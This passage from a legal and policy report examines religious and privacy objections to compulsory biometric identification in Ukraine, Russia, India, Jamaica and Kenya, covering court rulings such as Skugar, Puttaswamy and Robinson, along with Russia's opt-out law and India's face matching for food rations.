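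Passports for foreign travel are separate documents with a chip, and according to the same collection, the court has held that the law allows no religious exception to their fingerprint requirement. An objector who cannot accept fingerprinting therefore has valid identification at home but no ordinary passport for going abroad. The booklet also requires photographs, so it would not help anyone who shares the Hutterites' objection to being photographed. In 2019 the court found that Ukrainian law made no provision for head coverings in these photographs.

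Booklets are harder to use for online services. They have no chip for a phone to read, so a bank that wants to check one remotely will usually ask for a picture of its pages and a selfie to compare with the photograph. Many objectors hoped to avoid this face matching. Diia, the government's phone app, was built to display digital copies of chip cards and biometric travel passports, not booklets. The Grand Chamber's principle should help, since an online service that accepts only a chip or a face scan leaves no traditional method of identification. But the later rulings discussed here apply the principle to getting a booklet or keeping one valid, and they do not oblige a bank to keep a branch open.

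Parliament could now settle both problems. The Verkhovna Rada's *Parliamentary Study on the Legal Regulation of the Recording and Use of Human Biometric Data* (2026), prepared by its research service, calls the present rules on biometric data fragmentary and proposes the outline of a new law. Its list of areas for further regulation includes automated face recognition, retention periods and independent oversight, but not an alternative for people who refuse. A short clause could let migration offices issue booklets on request and require essential services to accept them. Parliament could instead abolish the booklet. Objectors would then have to use the 2018 ruling to challenge a newer and probably clearer statute, and could no longer argue that the rules contradict each other.

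## Russia's legal right to refuse state biometrics

Since December 2022, Russians have had a statutory right to stay out of the state's database of faces and voices without losing access to services. They don't have to give a religious reason or go to court, unlike objectors to Ukraine's passport card. The Russian Orthodox Church lobbied for this right after two decades of argument over taxpayer numbers.

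### The Church's position on numbers

Some of Russia's best-known monasteries, including the Trinity Lavra of St Sergius, Valaam and Optina Pustyn, joined the protests against taxpayer numbers that began in the late 1990s, according to Knorre and Murashova. Greek and Georgian fundamentalists already interpreted barcodes as the protesters did. In March 2000 the Holy Synod answered that people receive the Antichrist's mark only by deliberately renouncing Christ, which implies that a tax office cannot impose it on anyone.

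Church leaders still defended people who refused. Assemblies of bishops in 2008 and 2011 called for electronic identification to be voluntary. A 2013 assembly argued that forced digitisation violated believers' constitutional rights and was creating "a stratum of people debarred" from social and state life. The bishops thus thought the refusers had misread scripture but should be free to act on their belief. This is close to the rule courts follow when they test whether a belief is sincere rather than whether it is theologically correct. However, officials could also quote the bishops' view of scripture against Church members who refused.

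### Skugar and Others v. Russia

Tamara Skugar, Lidiya Dzyuba and Aleksandra Gavrutenko, born between 1936 and 1944, lived in Tarko-Sale, a town in northern Siberia. They were willing to pay their taxes but asked their tax inspectorate to cancel their twelve-digit taxpayer numbers, which they called a forerunner of the mark of the Antichrist. The inspectorate replied that the number did not replace anyone's Christian name, and quoted a Church theological commission's conclusion that accepting one had no religious significance.

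The women sued in 2004, pointing out that the tax system had worked without personal numbers before 1994, and lost twice. The trial court relied on a 2003 decision in which Russia's Constitutional Court said that any offensive digits in a taxpayer number were there by chance, and that the Tax Code allowed officials to change a number if the holder's religious convictions required it. Such a change would help someone whose number contained 666, but the three women objected to having any number.

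In *Tamara Skugar and Others v. Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the applicants' belief could in principle qualify for protection, although it conflicted with the Synod's statement, because nothing suggested that they were insincere. The court left open whether asking to cancel a number directly expressed that belief. It unanimously rejected the application because it found no interference with religious freedom. The tax office assigned numbers to everyone automatically and in the same way, so the women did not have to do anything. They objected only to the numbers' existence. Borrowing Chief Justice Burger's phrase from *Bowen v. Roy*, the court compared this to objecting to the government's filing cabinets. It added that a database needs entries in a uniform format and could not work if each person chose what to include.

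The court also said that the women had never had to use their numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the Tax Code as the decision quotes it. Every taxpayer had to put the number on documents sent to the tax office until 2006, when an amendment let people who were not self-employed give their name, birth details, address and passport details instead. The women may have had no tax documents to file at their age, but the court did not say so. The court also quoted part of Burger's opinion as a holding of the US Supreme Court. Unlike the filing-cabinet passage, that part did not have the support of a majority of the justices.

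The 2006 amendment lets people leave out the number for any reason, whereas Ukraine's similar arrangement requires a religious objection. The amendment did not satisfy the three women, whose numbers stayed in the database.

*Skugar* leaves room for a claim by someone who must act, such as by looking into a camera or speaking into a microphone. It gives very little support to a person whose bank sends an existing face template to the government, or whose face a street camera measures as she walks past. Both practices later became important in Russia.

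### How the banks filled the database

The Unified Biometric System stores templates of people's faces and voices. The central bank announced it in early 2017 as a way for customers enrolled at one bank to open accounts remotely at any other connected bank. In December 2017 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved a bill at second reading that would give the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Interior Ministry access to the data without the customer's consent, according to Meduza's *New draft legislation would grant Russian law enforcement sweeping access* (2017). Parliament declared the biometric system a state system in December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2022) reported.

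Russian banks began collecting biometric data before the state did. According to Riddle Russia's *Biometrics as a Kremlin tool*, the state-owned Sberbank started collecting customers' photographs and voice samples in 2016, and other banks followed. By the end of 2022, banks and other organisations held biometric data on about 70 million people, roughly half the population. More than 90% of it was in the banks' own databases, partly because the law did not require them to hand it over and each query to the state system cost a bank 200 roubles. Giving the data was officially voluntary, but people repeatedly reported that branches refused them services or cards unless they agreed.

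In July 2022 parliament passed a law obliging banks to transfer these records to the state system from March 2023. Human Rights Watch's *The Russian Government’s Advance on Biometric Data* (2022) objected that banks would not have to ask their customers first. Most customers who had given biometrics to a bank had been reluctant to let it share them with the government. The digital development ministry replied in August that nobody would collect biometric data without consent or take it from surveillance cameras, according to IAPP's *Russia clarifies bank biometric data order* (2022). This did not answer the criticism, which was about transferring data that banks already held. A customer who let Sberbank record her voice in 2017 had agreed to deal with a bank, and she might have refused if the police could have requested the recording.

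The government had a reasonable argument for centralising the data, because dozens of private databases are hard to inspect and to protect from leaks. According to AK&M's *The State Duma has supported a bill banning the collection of biometrics* (2022), the bill's supporters said it would stop "dubious" companies from collecting biometrics and let people withdraw their data. But a single database is a more valuable target for hackers and easier for the security services to use.

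### The Patriarch's letter and law 572-FZ

While the bill was before the Duma in late 2022, Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, wrote to the speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin. He asked for a "fundamental and unconditional right of the citizens to refuse biometric identification", with absolute guarantees against discrimination, according to Meduza's *Russian Patriarch Kirill urges State Duma to uphold ‘fundamental right’*. He also agreed with experts who say no database is completely safe from leaks. Biometric Update's *Russian Orthodox Church warns against mandatory biometric data collection* adds that he wanted a complete ban on collecting children's biometrics and complained that there had been no public hearings. But he accepted that the state needed to regulate biometrics after years of almost uncontrolled commercial collection.

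The arguments in these reports are about leaks, discrimination and public oversight, and nearly all of them could be made without appealing to religion. Kirill was harder to ignore than the protesters of the 1990s because he rarely criticises government policy. According to the Orthodoxia News Agency, church officials negotiated with the ministry and a Duma committee, which accepted some of their amendments while others remained under discussion.

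President Putin signed the law, 572-FZ, in December 2022. Zakhar Mitianov, a legal scholar at the Higher School of Economics, sets out its terms in *Compulsory and Voluntary Biometrics* (2024). Companies can no longer keep their own biometric databases, and only accredited organisations can work with the state system. Article 3 gives people most of what Kirill asked for:

- Nobody has to provide biometrics for the purposes the law covers.
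- Businesses and public offices may not make goods or services conditional on a biometric check.
- People can see which consents they have given, withdraw them, and demand that the operator block or destroy their data.

The right is limited, however, because Article 1 of the law excludes intelligence work, foreign policy, migration records, the issuing of identity documents, public health and some other areas. In many of these, officials can process biometrics without consent under a separate law on personal data.

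Article 13 also requires anyone entering a restricted facility, including its workers, to pass a check through the state system. Mitianov calls this "voluntary-compulsory" biometrics, but defends it because of the danger of sabotage in wartime. Security is a stronger argument here than it was in Alberta, since one saboteur at a weapons plant could do far more harm than one fraudulent driving licence. Still, a plant employs guards who could check a few objectors by other means. Beverly Butcher kept his right to work without a hand scan because his employer already had a keypad, but Article 13 would bar a Russian worker with the same belief from entering a restricted workplace.

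### Refusing in practice

When Mitianov wrote, people could consent through a mobile app but could refuse only in writing and in person at a public service centre. This made refusal slower than consent, especially for people who lived far from a centre or had difficulty travelling. Objectors may now be able to avoid the trip. *How to opt out of biometrics*, a post on ateo.digital's company blog, explains how to delete a biometric template free of charge at a centre or through Gosuslugi, the government's online portal. It says people who do so keep their bank accounts, medical care and ordinary public services, but lose remote biometric services such as paying by face.

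The same company's *Biometrics in banks, transport, and Gosuslugi* warns that organisations often process biometrics "by default" when someone opens an account. The warning is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but it matches the earlier reports of pressure in branches. People also need to know that they can refuse, yet in a June 2023 poll cited by Mitianov, only 55% of respondents knew what biometrics were. About a third disliked the idea of handing over their own, and 26% approved.

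Since December 2023, a company that breaks the rules on placing biometrics in the system has faced a fine of 500,000 to one million roubles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Law No. 589-FZ establishing liability for the illegal placement*. Processing personal data without valid written consent can bring a fine of up to 1.5 million roubles. Fines of that size would hardly affect Sberbank, which has more than 100 million customers, unless regulators imposed them repeatedly. They also don't help a customer who needs a bank card today. A rule that made the branch record its refusal and gave a regulator a few days to overturn it would help her more.

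By October 2026, 55 million people were registered in the state system and had made 450 million transactions, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Biometrics users have made 450 million transactions* (2026). They had used it to pay in shops and on public transport, rent scooters and order energy drinks. At the end of 2022, the system held less than a tenth of the data on 70 million people. Transfers from banks probably explain much of the growth since then, so the 55 million did not necessarily all choose to join.

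Deletion gives these people a way out, but it comes too late for anyone who believes that entering the system is itself a sin.

### Online loans from March 2027

From 1 March 2027, borrowers will have to pass a check through the state biometric system to take out a microloan online, according to the system's operator, but they can still get one at a lender's office without biometrics. *Online microloans impossible without biometrics from 1 March 2027* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes Vladislav Svyatik, the operator's deputy head. He said the check would stop criminals from borrowing with someone else's documents or through a hacked Gosuslugi account. Lenders would learn only whether the borrower's face and voice matched.

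This is a good reason for a stronger check. No clerk sees the borrower, and the victim of such a fraud may discover it only when a lender demands repayment. Irina Mikheeva (2025) argues in the law journal *Lex Genetica* that fraud statistics have discredited the passwords and codes that banks used before. In October 2026 Zulfiya Kakhrumanova, a deputy chair of the central bank, called biometrics the most secure form of identification (RIA Novosti, 2026).

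Lenders are less enthusiastic. Current rules require checks of both face and voice, and in August 2026 an industry council asked the central bank to allow checks by face alone, according to BFM (2026). In November T-Bank asked for a longer moratorium on the requirement for microfinance companies and warned that the market would otherwise collapse, Vedomosti (2026) reported. Lenders have an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, but the central bank shares part of their concern. Ilya Kochetkov, who heads its department for non-bank lending, expects the rule, which is meant to protect borrowers from fraud, to make some customers leave and perhaps turn to illegal lenders, according to Vesti (2026).

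The rule also exposes an ambiguity in the ban on denying services. Refusers lose only some convenience if the service is understood as a loan, since they can still get one at an office, but they lose the service entirely if it is understood as an online loan. The first reading is reasonable for someone who lives near an office, but a borrower in a remote village may have none within reach, and a lender that operates only online has no offices. Officials could reduce the problem by letting a post office or public service centre check the borrower's passport and confirm it to the lender, which would preserve the safeguard of an in-person check that online lending lacks.

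In June 2026 the digital development ministry drafted a decree to expand the use of biometrics for remote financial services and for obtaining electronic signatures, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). If each new rule applies only online, people will keep the legal right to refuse, but those who use it will be able to do fewer things without travelling. The value of the right will then depend on how many staffed counters remain open.

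### Cameras and security agencies

People cannot opt out of face recognition by police cameras. Cameras on Moscow's streets and in its metro compare the faces of passers-by with the Interior Ministry's databases. Riddle Russia reports that after the mobilisation of September 2022, police used the metro cameras to find and detain people who had taken part in earlier protests. The authorities also planned to use the cameras to find men evading conscription. Under 572-FZ, the FSB and the Interior Ministry can obtain biometric templates from the state system with a valid request.

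Deleting a template denies the agencies that copy, but the person's photograph remains in passport records because the law excludes the issuing of identity documents. Similarly, the ministry's 2022 promise not to take biometrics from surveillance cameras concerns only what goes into the state system. It does not prevent police from searching camera footage for faces they already have on file.

The value of the opt-out depends on the reason for refusing. Butcher believed that taking part in a biometric system was a pledge of allegiance to the Antichrist. A right not to enrol would have met most of his objection, since walking past a camera involves no pledge. The Orthodox writer Valery Filimonov, who sees biometrics as a human claim to omniscience, would gain far less, as would a secular objector who refuses to take part in mass surveillance. They could opt out of biometrics for metro fares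 and bank accounts, but the state would still measure their faces without their agreement, which is the use they fear most.

The opt-out cannot easily be extended to street cameras. A camera searching a crowd has to measure every face before the software can tell whose it is, so it would have to scan refusers to recognise them. Police can also fairly argue that wanted criminals would be the first to opt out. Protection has to come from limits on the searches themselves, such as requiring a judge's approval, restricting watch lists to people suspected of serious crimes, and immediately deleting everyone else's templates. These limits would protect people whether or not they had opted out, but independent courts and regulators would have to enforce them.

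Alyona Popova, a human rights activist, sued the Moscow mayor's office in 2019, arguing that its cameras violated the constitution and the law on personal data. In 2020, she and the politician Vladimir Milov complained to the European Court of Human Rights about face recognition at protests. Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention in September 2022, three months before Putin signed 572-FZ, so Russians cannot ask the court to review how the authorities have used 572-FZ.

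## Compulsory national biometric identity before the courts of India and Jamaica

In March 2018 a Christian from Mumbai asked India's Supreme Court to excuse his family from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number. The judges would not consider his religious argument, but six months later their ruling on a wider privacy challenge gave families like his part of what he wanted. In 2019 a Jamaican court drew on the dissent from that ruling when it struck down a law that would have prosecuted people for refusing to enrol.

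### How Aadhaar became hard to avoid

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to one person's biometric data. At enrolment, an agency records the person's name, date of birth, gender and address, takes a photograph, and scans the fingerprints and irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India stores these details in a central database and never reassigns the number. When the holder later claims a benefit, the office or shop sends the number and a fresh scan to the authority, which compares them with the record and answers yes or no.

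The central government began the scheme by executive order in 2009, and parliament passed a law for it only in 2016. Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act lets governments demand the number, or proof of having applied for one, from anyone claiming a subsidy, benefit or service paid for by the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. By June 2021 ministries had applied this section to 312 schemes, according to a minister's answer to parliament reported by Moneylife. Other rules required the number for income tax, bank accounts and mobile phones, and some schools also asked for it.

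Officials had a strong case for such a system. Welfare schemes cost about 3% of GDP, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), but the government often could not establish who was entitled to the money, and some of it was lost to corruption and theft. Aadhaar also gave many poor people identification that offices across the country would recognise.

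### John Abraham's petition

St Xavier's College in Mumbai refused to admit John Abraham's son because he had no Aadhaar number. Abraham then asked the Supreme Court to exempt the whole family as "conscientious objectors", according to NDTV's *Cannot apply for Aadhaar, devoted Christian tells Supreme Court*. He believed Aadhaar was the mark and number of the beast. Like Frances Quaring in Nebraska, he had reached his view by studying the Bible himself, and he did not claim to speak for all Christians. Scroll.in's *Aadhaar impinges upon fundamental right to follow religious faith* adds that he thought nobody could live day to day without the number.

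Chief Justice Dipak Misra and four colleagues were already hearing many other challenges to Aadhaar. They told Abraham's lawyer, Sanjay Hegde, that they would not get into "the religious angle as it is purely a legal issue", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court stays away from religious side of Aadhaar*. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud asked whether someone could also say that his conscience did not allow him to pay taxes, and NDTV reported that Hegde gave no answer.

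A reasonable answer was that a person who refuses to pay tax leaves others to pay more, while a student who proves his identity with a birth certificate and school records places little burden on others. Ukraine's Tax Code lets religious objectors refuse the taxpayer number but still requires them to pay the tax. The government could have replied that a single number makes it possible to detect duplicate claims that paper records miss, which is a good reason to require it for welfare payments but a weak one for college admission.

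The judges' distinction between religion and law is also hard to follow. Outlook India's *In The Supreme Court, A 'Devoted Christian', Quoting The Bible, Seeks Exemption* reports that Hegde relied on Article 25 of the constitution, which protects freedom of conscience. Whether that article covered Abraham was a legal question. In 1986 the same court had ordered a school in Kerala to take back three Jehovah's Witness children who stood for the national anthem but would not sing it. It ruled that judges should ask whether a belief is genuinely held, not whether it appeals to them.

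The judges could still have ruled against Abraham. Article 25 lets the state regulate secular activities associated with religion, and they might have treated identification as one. If they had rejected the claim and given reasons, officials and other believers would have known how the law applied to them.

### The judgment of September 2018

India's Supreme Court held in August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. On 26 September 2018 it applied that ruling to the Aadhaar Act and upheld most of the Act by four votes to one. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote separately but agreed with most of it.

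| Where people had to use Aadhaar | Majority's ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rations and other state-funded welfare | Lawful | Legitimate aim and little intrusion on privacy |
| Income tax | Lawful | Removes duplicate taxpayer numbers |
| Bank accounts | Unlawful | Disproportionate, because banks would have to block unlinked accounts |
| Mobile phones | Unlawful | No law authorised the demand |
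| School admission | Unlawful | Admission is neither a service nor a subsidy |
| Private firms using it by contract | Unlawful | A contract is not a law, and firms could exploit the data |

Bhushan would have kept the rule on bank accounts, according to SCC Online.

Sikri, writing for the majority, acknowledged that although enrolment was voluntary, for anyone seeking a benefit "it virtually becomes compulsory". The court accepted this de facto compulsion. On necessity, the majority asked whether any less restrictive option would be equally effective and found none. That standard is hard for objectors to meet, because almost any paper alternative will catch slightly fewer duplicates than a search of everyone's fingerprints and irises.

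Sikri then weighed control over one's own information against a decent standard of living, treating both as forms of dignity. He thought the scheme took away little of the first and provided much of the second. This reasoning works for a claimant who doesn't mind enrolling, but for an objector, food and privacy conflict only because the state has made food conditional on giving up privacy. Sikri wrote that the state may never rob people of their liberty in exchange for welfare, but he did not explain how that principle would apply to someone who could not enrol in good conscience.

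The challengers also argued that faulty scans would cut off people who were entitled to help. The authority said its biometric checks were 99.76% accurate, and Sikri replied that abandoning Aadhaar would make 99.76% of beneficiaries suffer for the sake of the rest. If 1.2 billion people each went through one check, an error rate of 0.24% would produce almost three million failures. Most people could have gone on using Aadhaar while others used a fallback channel, so the court did not have to choose between keeping it and scrapping it.

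The majority wanted a fallback for people whose biometrics failed. It recorded the attorney general's promise that no deserving person would lose a benefit because of a failed check, and suggested regulations to let people who were blind or had damaged fingers prove their identity by other means. Later rulings examined how well this worked in ration shops.

Children got more protection. Parents must consent to their enrolment, and officials may not deny a benefit to a child who cannot produce a number but must accept other documents instead. A parent who refuses consent should therefore be able to claim for a child without giving up the objection. Stephen Roy's daughter in Pennsylvania would have kept her benefits under such a rule. Enrolled children may also leave the scheme as adults if they do not want its benefits.

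Adult refusers got much less. Those who had enrolled before the 2016 Act could leave the scheme if they refused consent, but the majority added that anyone who needed a subsidy would need Aadhaar in any case. The Act allows people who have not been assigned a number to use another means of identification, but Meenakshi Arora, a lawyer for other challengers, complained that the rules made Aadhaar compulsory anyway. The majority read Section 7 as requiring such people to show at least that they had applied for a number, so the provision helps people who are waiting for one but not those who believe it would be wrong to apply.

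Chandrachud, who had asked the question about taxes, would have struck down the whole Act. One reason was that the government had passed it as a money bill, which limits the powers of parliament's upper house, although much of the Act had nothing to do with public spending.

His other reasons are closer to objectors' concerns. He pointed out that the Act offered no options to people who did not want to submit identity information during a check. He thought people should be able to see, correct and delete their data at any time, because a leaked biometric is "compromised forever". He also feared that putting the number into every database would let anyone with access combine separate records into a profile of a person's life. On exclusion, he wrote that rights cannot "depend on algorithms or probabilities". He would have frozen the existing data for a year and then had it destroyed unless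 parliament passed a law that met his objections.

### What objectors gained without a ruling on conscience

The majority's ruling on schools covered Abraham's complaint about his son, who was entering higher secondary school. The finding that admission is neither a service nor a subsidy helped him. The constitutional right to education probably did not, because it applies only from the age of six to 14. His family could also keep bank accounts and phones without an Aadhaar number. They did not have to prove that they were sincere, and secular objectors gained the same protections.

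The majority also held that Section 7 does not cover benefits a person has earned, such as a government employee's pension. This gave T Pachhinga, the retired constable in Mizoram who had expected to lose his pension, a good legal argument for keeping it.

Despite these gains, objectors still needed Aadhaar where the state had the most leverage over them. Poor objectors needed it for rations and other subsidies, and better-off objectors needed it for income tax. Only people who neither paid income tax nor took subsidies could easily avoid enrolling. A ruling on conscience might have exempted the others, or at least forced the government to explain why it could not exempt them. The victory on mobile phones was also fragile, because the court had objected to the lack of a law, and parliament could pass one.

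### Refusers in Mizoram and Meghalaya

Organised religious opposition continued in two mainly Christian states of north-eastern India. In Mizoram, a headmaster named Lalzirliana chaired Mizos Against Biometric Enrolment. According to Northeast Now, he at first set aside his doubts about the data collection, but changed his mind after a government stenographer described a vision from God in which enrolment violated the Bible. He then left the Presbyterian Church because it encouraged people to enrol.

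Lalzirliana compared the refusal to Hindus not eating beef and Muslims not eating pork. His group believed that enrolment was the beginning of the mark, and that people who enrolled would become instruments of the beast and go to hell, though it did not think that India or Aadhaar was the beast. Beverly Butcher saw his employer's hand scanner in much the same way.

When the group heard that its members might lose their subsidised rations, it wrote to the National Legal Services Authority, a public legal aid body, and sent copies to India's president and several other officials. The journalist Sangzuala Hmar reported that, according to food department officials, members were still getting their rations. This was the accommodation the objectors needed most, and local officials appear to have made it without a court order. But it gave the families no right they could enforce if a new official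 took a stricter view.

The share of Mizoram's population with Aadhaar rose from about 80% in September 2017 to 94% in February 2018. In India TV's *Over 94 per cent people in Mizoram now have Aadhaar cards* (2018), a state official said that people who had refused on religious grounds had relented because benefits were difficult to get without a card. About 100 government employees reportedly retired early to avoid linking their records to Aadhaar.

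The group claimed that about 100,000 people would refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the official figures. By that count, roughly 65,000 people in a state of about 1.1 million had no card, and some of them must have had other reasons. But the count was taken after months of pressure, so it excludes anyone who objected but eventually accepted a card.

In Meghalaya, only 23% of people had enrolled in Aadhaar by September 2018. The Morung Express' *Over 1,000 in Meghalaya seek to opt out of Aadhaar* reported in November 2017 that 1,202 people had signed papers to withdraw, saying officials had misled them or threatened them with losing their rights as citizens. By the end of 2017, more than 1,500 had written to the national authority asking it to delete their data. The Meghalaya Peoples Committee on Aadhaar, which ran the campaign, got no reply, according to Scroll.in's *For Meghalaya group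 who believe Aadhaar is the mark of the devil*.

The committee also filed two affidavits in the Supreme Court case. In one, it compared using a single number for every transaction to being marked by the devil. The judgment mentioned neither. Kyrsoibor Pyrtuh, a Presbyterian pastor, said the court should have commented, "negative or positive", because the issue mattered to people there.

The committee called the right to leave "partial relief". Meghalaya's tribal population pays no income tax, so its members could give up Aadhaar if they also gave up subsidies. Many who had signed the letters were poor, lived in remote areas and could not afford to lose those subsidies. The low enrolment rate also weakens the claim that welfare cannot work without an Aadhaar number, since the state must have been helping many people who did not have one.

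Some believers in Mizoram also refuse other registers. In September 2026 the state's chief electoral officer, Garima Gupta, went to the town of Champhai to meet members of the Delete Church, who did not want to be on the electoral roll. During a revision of the roll, 309 people on the previous roll refused to be included on religious grounds, according to ThePrint's *Mizoram CEO meets church members who opted not to be voters* (2026). That is fewer than one for every 2,500 of the 828,906 names on the draft roll. Officials can accommodate them easily because a person who stays off the roll gives up a vote but claims nothing from the state. Gupta's visit also gave them more attention than the 1,500 people in Meghalaya received.

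### Robinson v. Attorney General in Jamaica

Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 went further than Aadhaar. It required every citizen, and everyone who lived in the country for at least six months of the year, to apply for enrolment. Refusing without a reasonable excuse was an offence punishable by a fine. According to the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Julian J Robinson v. The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), the state would have collected a photograph, fingerprints, eye colour and signature, and could have added iris scans or vein patterns. If it could get neither of those, it could have taken footprints, toe prints or palm prints instead.

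Public bodies would have had to ask for the new number or card before providing goods or services, except in emergencies or where health or life was at risk. Private firms could also have asked for it. A religious objector might have claimed a reasonable excuse in a criminal court, but could still have struggled to get a passport or other public services.

Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, challenged the law before it came into force. He was not a conscientious refuser, and his party supported a national identity system in principle. The attorney general, Marlene Malahoo-Forte, dismissed parts of his claim as "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right". Chief Justice Bryan Sykes replied that any citizen may bring a constitutional claim.

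On 12 April 2019 all three judges ruled for Robinson. Sykes held that making people hand over biometric data was a search, and that keeping the data was a further interference with private life. His holding goes further than *Roy* and *Skugar*, which gave objectors no protection against numbers the state already held.

The state then had to justify the law, but it had filed only one affidavit with a policy paper attached, which Sykes found very thin evidence. Nobody had shown that passports or other existing documents had become unreliable, or explained why a voluntary scheme would fail to give secure identification to people who wanted it. The only advantages Sykes could see in compulsion were faster enrolment and wider coverage, and he thought neither was enough. He drew on Canadian law, but unlike the majority in the Hutterites' case, he would not accept a government's policy choice in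 place of evidence.

The government's best argument was that a compulsory system needs a way to enforce enrolment. A register that covers everyone also catches duplicates better than a voluntary one. But the law was meant to provide reliable identification, and a person who stays out of a voluntary register does not make anyone else's card less reliable.

Both sides cited the Indian judgment, issued a month before the hearing. Sykes listed more than a dozen differences between the schemes and preferred Chandrachud's view that a biometric database needs an independent regulator. Justice David Batts also quoted the dissent at length, according to Biometric Update's *Jamaica's Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system*, and pointed out that Jamaica's constitution, unlike India's, expressly protects privacy.

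Sykes described Aadhaar too favourably when he called it voluntary and said that people without a number could get benefits with other identification. The Indian majority had admitted that enrolment was virtually compulsory for people claiming benefits, and one of the passages he cited concerned people whose scans fail, not people who never enrol. The clearest difference between the two schemes was that Jamaica would have prosecuted people who refused to enrol, while India left them without rations.

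The judges struck down the whole Act because they thought the remaining provisions could not stand alone, as Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019) reports. Sykes added that even a voluntary scheme would have been unconstitutional with such weak data protection.

### Jamaica's voluntary card

The Parliament of Jamaica's *National Identification and Registration Act, 2021* set up a new identification system. In April 2024 a minister called the new card "voluntary, voluntary, voluntary", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Reforming digital identification in Jamaica's low-trust environment*. She was responding to false rumours on social media, which suggests that many people still did not believe the card was voluntary.

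About 2,300 people enrolled in Jamaica's national ID system in April 2026, and the registration authority hoped to reach 100,000 enrolments by the end of the financial year, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026). At April's pace, enrolments would total fewer than 30,000 in a year. Some religious groups call the system the mark of the beast because it takes fingerprints and facial scans. Bishop Roy Notice, who heads an umbrella group of churches, said his organisation was neither for nor against it, and that public confidence would depend on people's experience as well as the promises in the law.

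The new law requires organisations to accept the card but does not require people to hold one. All ten members of the Jamaica Bankers Association now accept it alongside passports, driving licences and voter cards. A person who refuses the new card can therefore still open a basic account, but needs another government photo identity card and a taxpayer number. Someone who shares the Hutterites' objection to photographs would still be unable to open one.

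Jamaica's card could also become harder to refuse, as Ireland's Public Services Card did. The head of the registration authority said the government wants the Jamaican card to be "the trusted means of proving identity" across the public sector. Jamaicans will keep a real choice only if offices continue to accept the older documents.

### Kenya and the people its registers shut out

Kenyan courts have dealt mainly with people who want identity documents and cannot get them. In 2020 the High Court allowed an earlier biometric scheme, Huduma Namba, to continue only if the government put proper rules in place, and warned that people without existing papers might be shut out. In January 2025 the High Court in Garissa ruled for thousands of Kenyan Somalis whom officials had wrongly recorded as refugees. Because of the error, they had missed out on schooling, work and passports, according to Human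 Rights Watch (2025). The court ordered the government to issue nationality documents to the applicants.

These claimants wanted the state to record them correctly. A correction would not have helped Abraham, who wanted the state not to record his family at all. Offices could have helped both by accepting other evidence of identity while the disputes continued.

Another Kenyan ruling is more useful to objectors. In July 2024 Justice Lawrence Mugambi paused Maisha Namba, the successor to Huduma Namba, because mass enrolment would be difficult to undo if the court later found the scheme unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*. The same reasoning is stronger for someone who believes that enrolling is itself a sin. A court set the pause aside weeks later, in August, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery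 back on, court sets aside latest injunction*, while the constitutional challenge continued. The scheme had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026, according to *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026).

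## Face matching for food rations and bank accounts in India

India's 2018 Aadhaar judgment let the government require the biometric number for state-funded welfare. In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development went further by requiring a face match before pregnant women, new mothers and young children could receive take-home rations, which are packets of supplementary food. Families collect the packets from anganwadi centres, which provide local childcare and nutrition. Workers at the roughly 1.4 million centres check faces with the Poshan Tracker, a phone app launched in 2021 that also records attendance, children's growth and food deliveries.

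Officials had good reasons to want a check on who received the food. According to *Poshan Tracker* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau, workers used to keep 11 paper registers and had no system for authenticating the people listed in them. A dishonest worker could invent a child, or keep a family on the roll after it had moved away, and sell the food. A face match gives the ministry some evidence that a packet reached a real person who was entitled to it. A worker wrongly accused of theft can use the same record as a defence.

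### How a mother collects her ration

1. Registration. The worker enters the woman's Aadhaar details in the app. The woman then reads out a one-time password, which arrives on the mobile number linked to her Aadhaar record.
2. First photograph. The worker photographs her, and the software tests that she is a live person and compares her face with her Aadhaar photograph. If a child has no Aadhaar number, the app uses a parent's identity, usually the mother's.
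3. Collection. When she comes for food, the worker points the phone at her again. The screen tells her to keep her face straight and blink once.
4. Result. If the app finds a match, the worker hands over the packets. If it does not, they try again with better light or a different angle.

Where there is no signal, the worker can match faces offline and upload the data within five days. A pregnant woman, nursing mother or adolescent girl who cannot reach the centre can nominate someone to collect for her. The recipient must still have registered to use either option.

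It is unclear how often a woman has to pass the face match. In August 2025 the news site LatestLY reported that registration happened once and face matching every month. A year later a junior minister, Savitri Thakur, told parliament that the password and "Aadhar face matching" were needed only "ONCE in entire life cycle of the beneficiary". Both could be true if the app compares a woman's face with her Aadhaar photograph once, and after that with the newer photograph from her registration.

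Small error rates add up when checks are repeated. If, for illustration, the false non-match rate were 1% and a woman faced 12 independent monthly checks, her chance of at least one rejection in the year would be 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, compared with 1% for a single check. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a face that the software rejects in March will often fail again in April. Fewer than 11% of women would then be turned away during the year, but some of them would lose food month after month.

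*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the software's accuracy on pregnant women. A researcher at Aalto University in Finland examined the app's installation file for Rizwan and found ML Kit, a free Google toolkit. Google said that ML Kit cannot recognise individuals, and the researcher agreed that it is designed to detect faces. Some other component must therefore compare the two faces, so Rizwan's conclusion that a Google algorithm was deciding who got food goes too far. The public does not know which model makes the comparison or what cutoff it uses.

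### What the official figures measure

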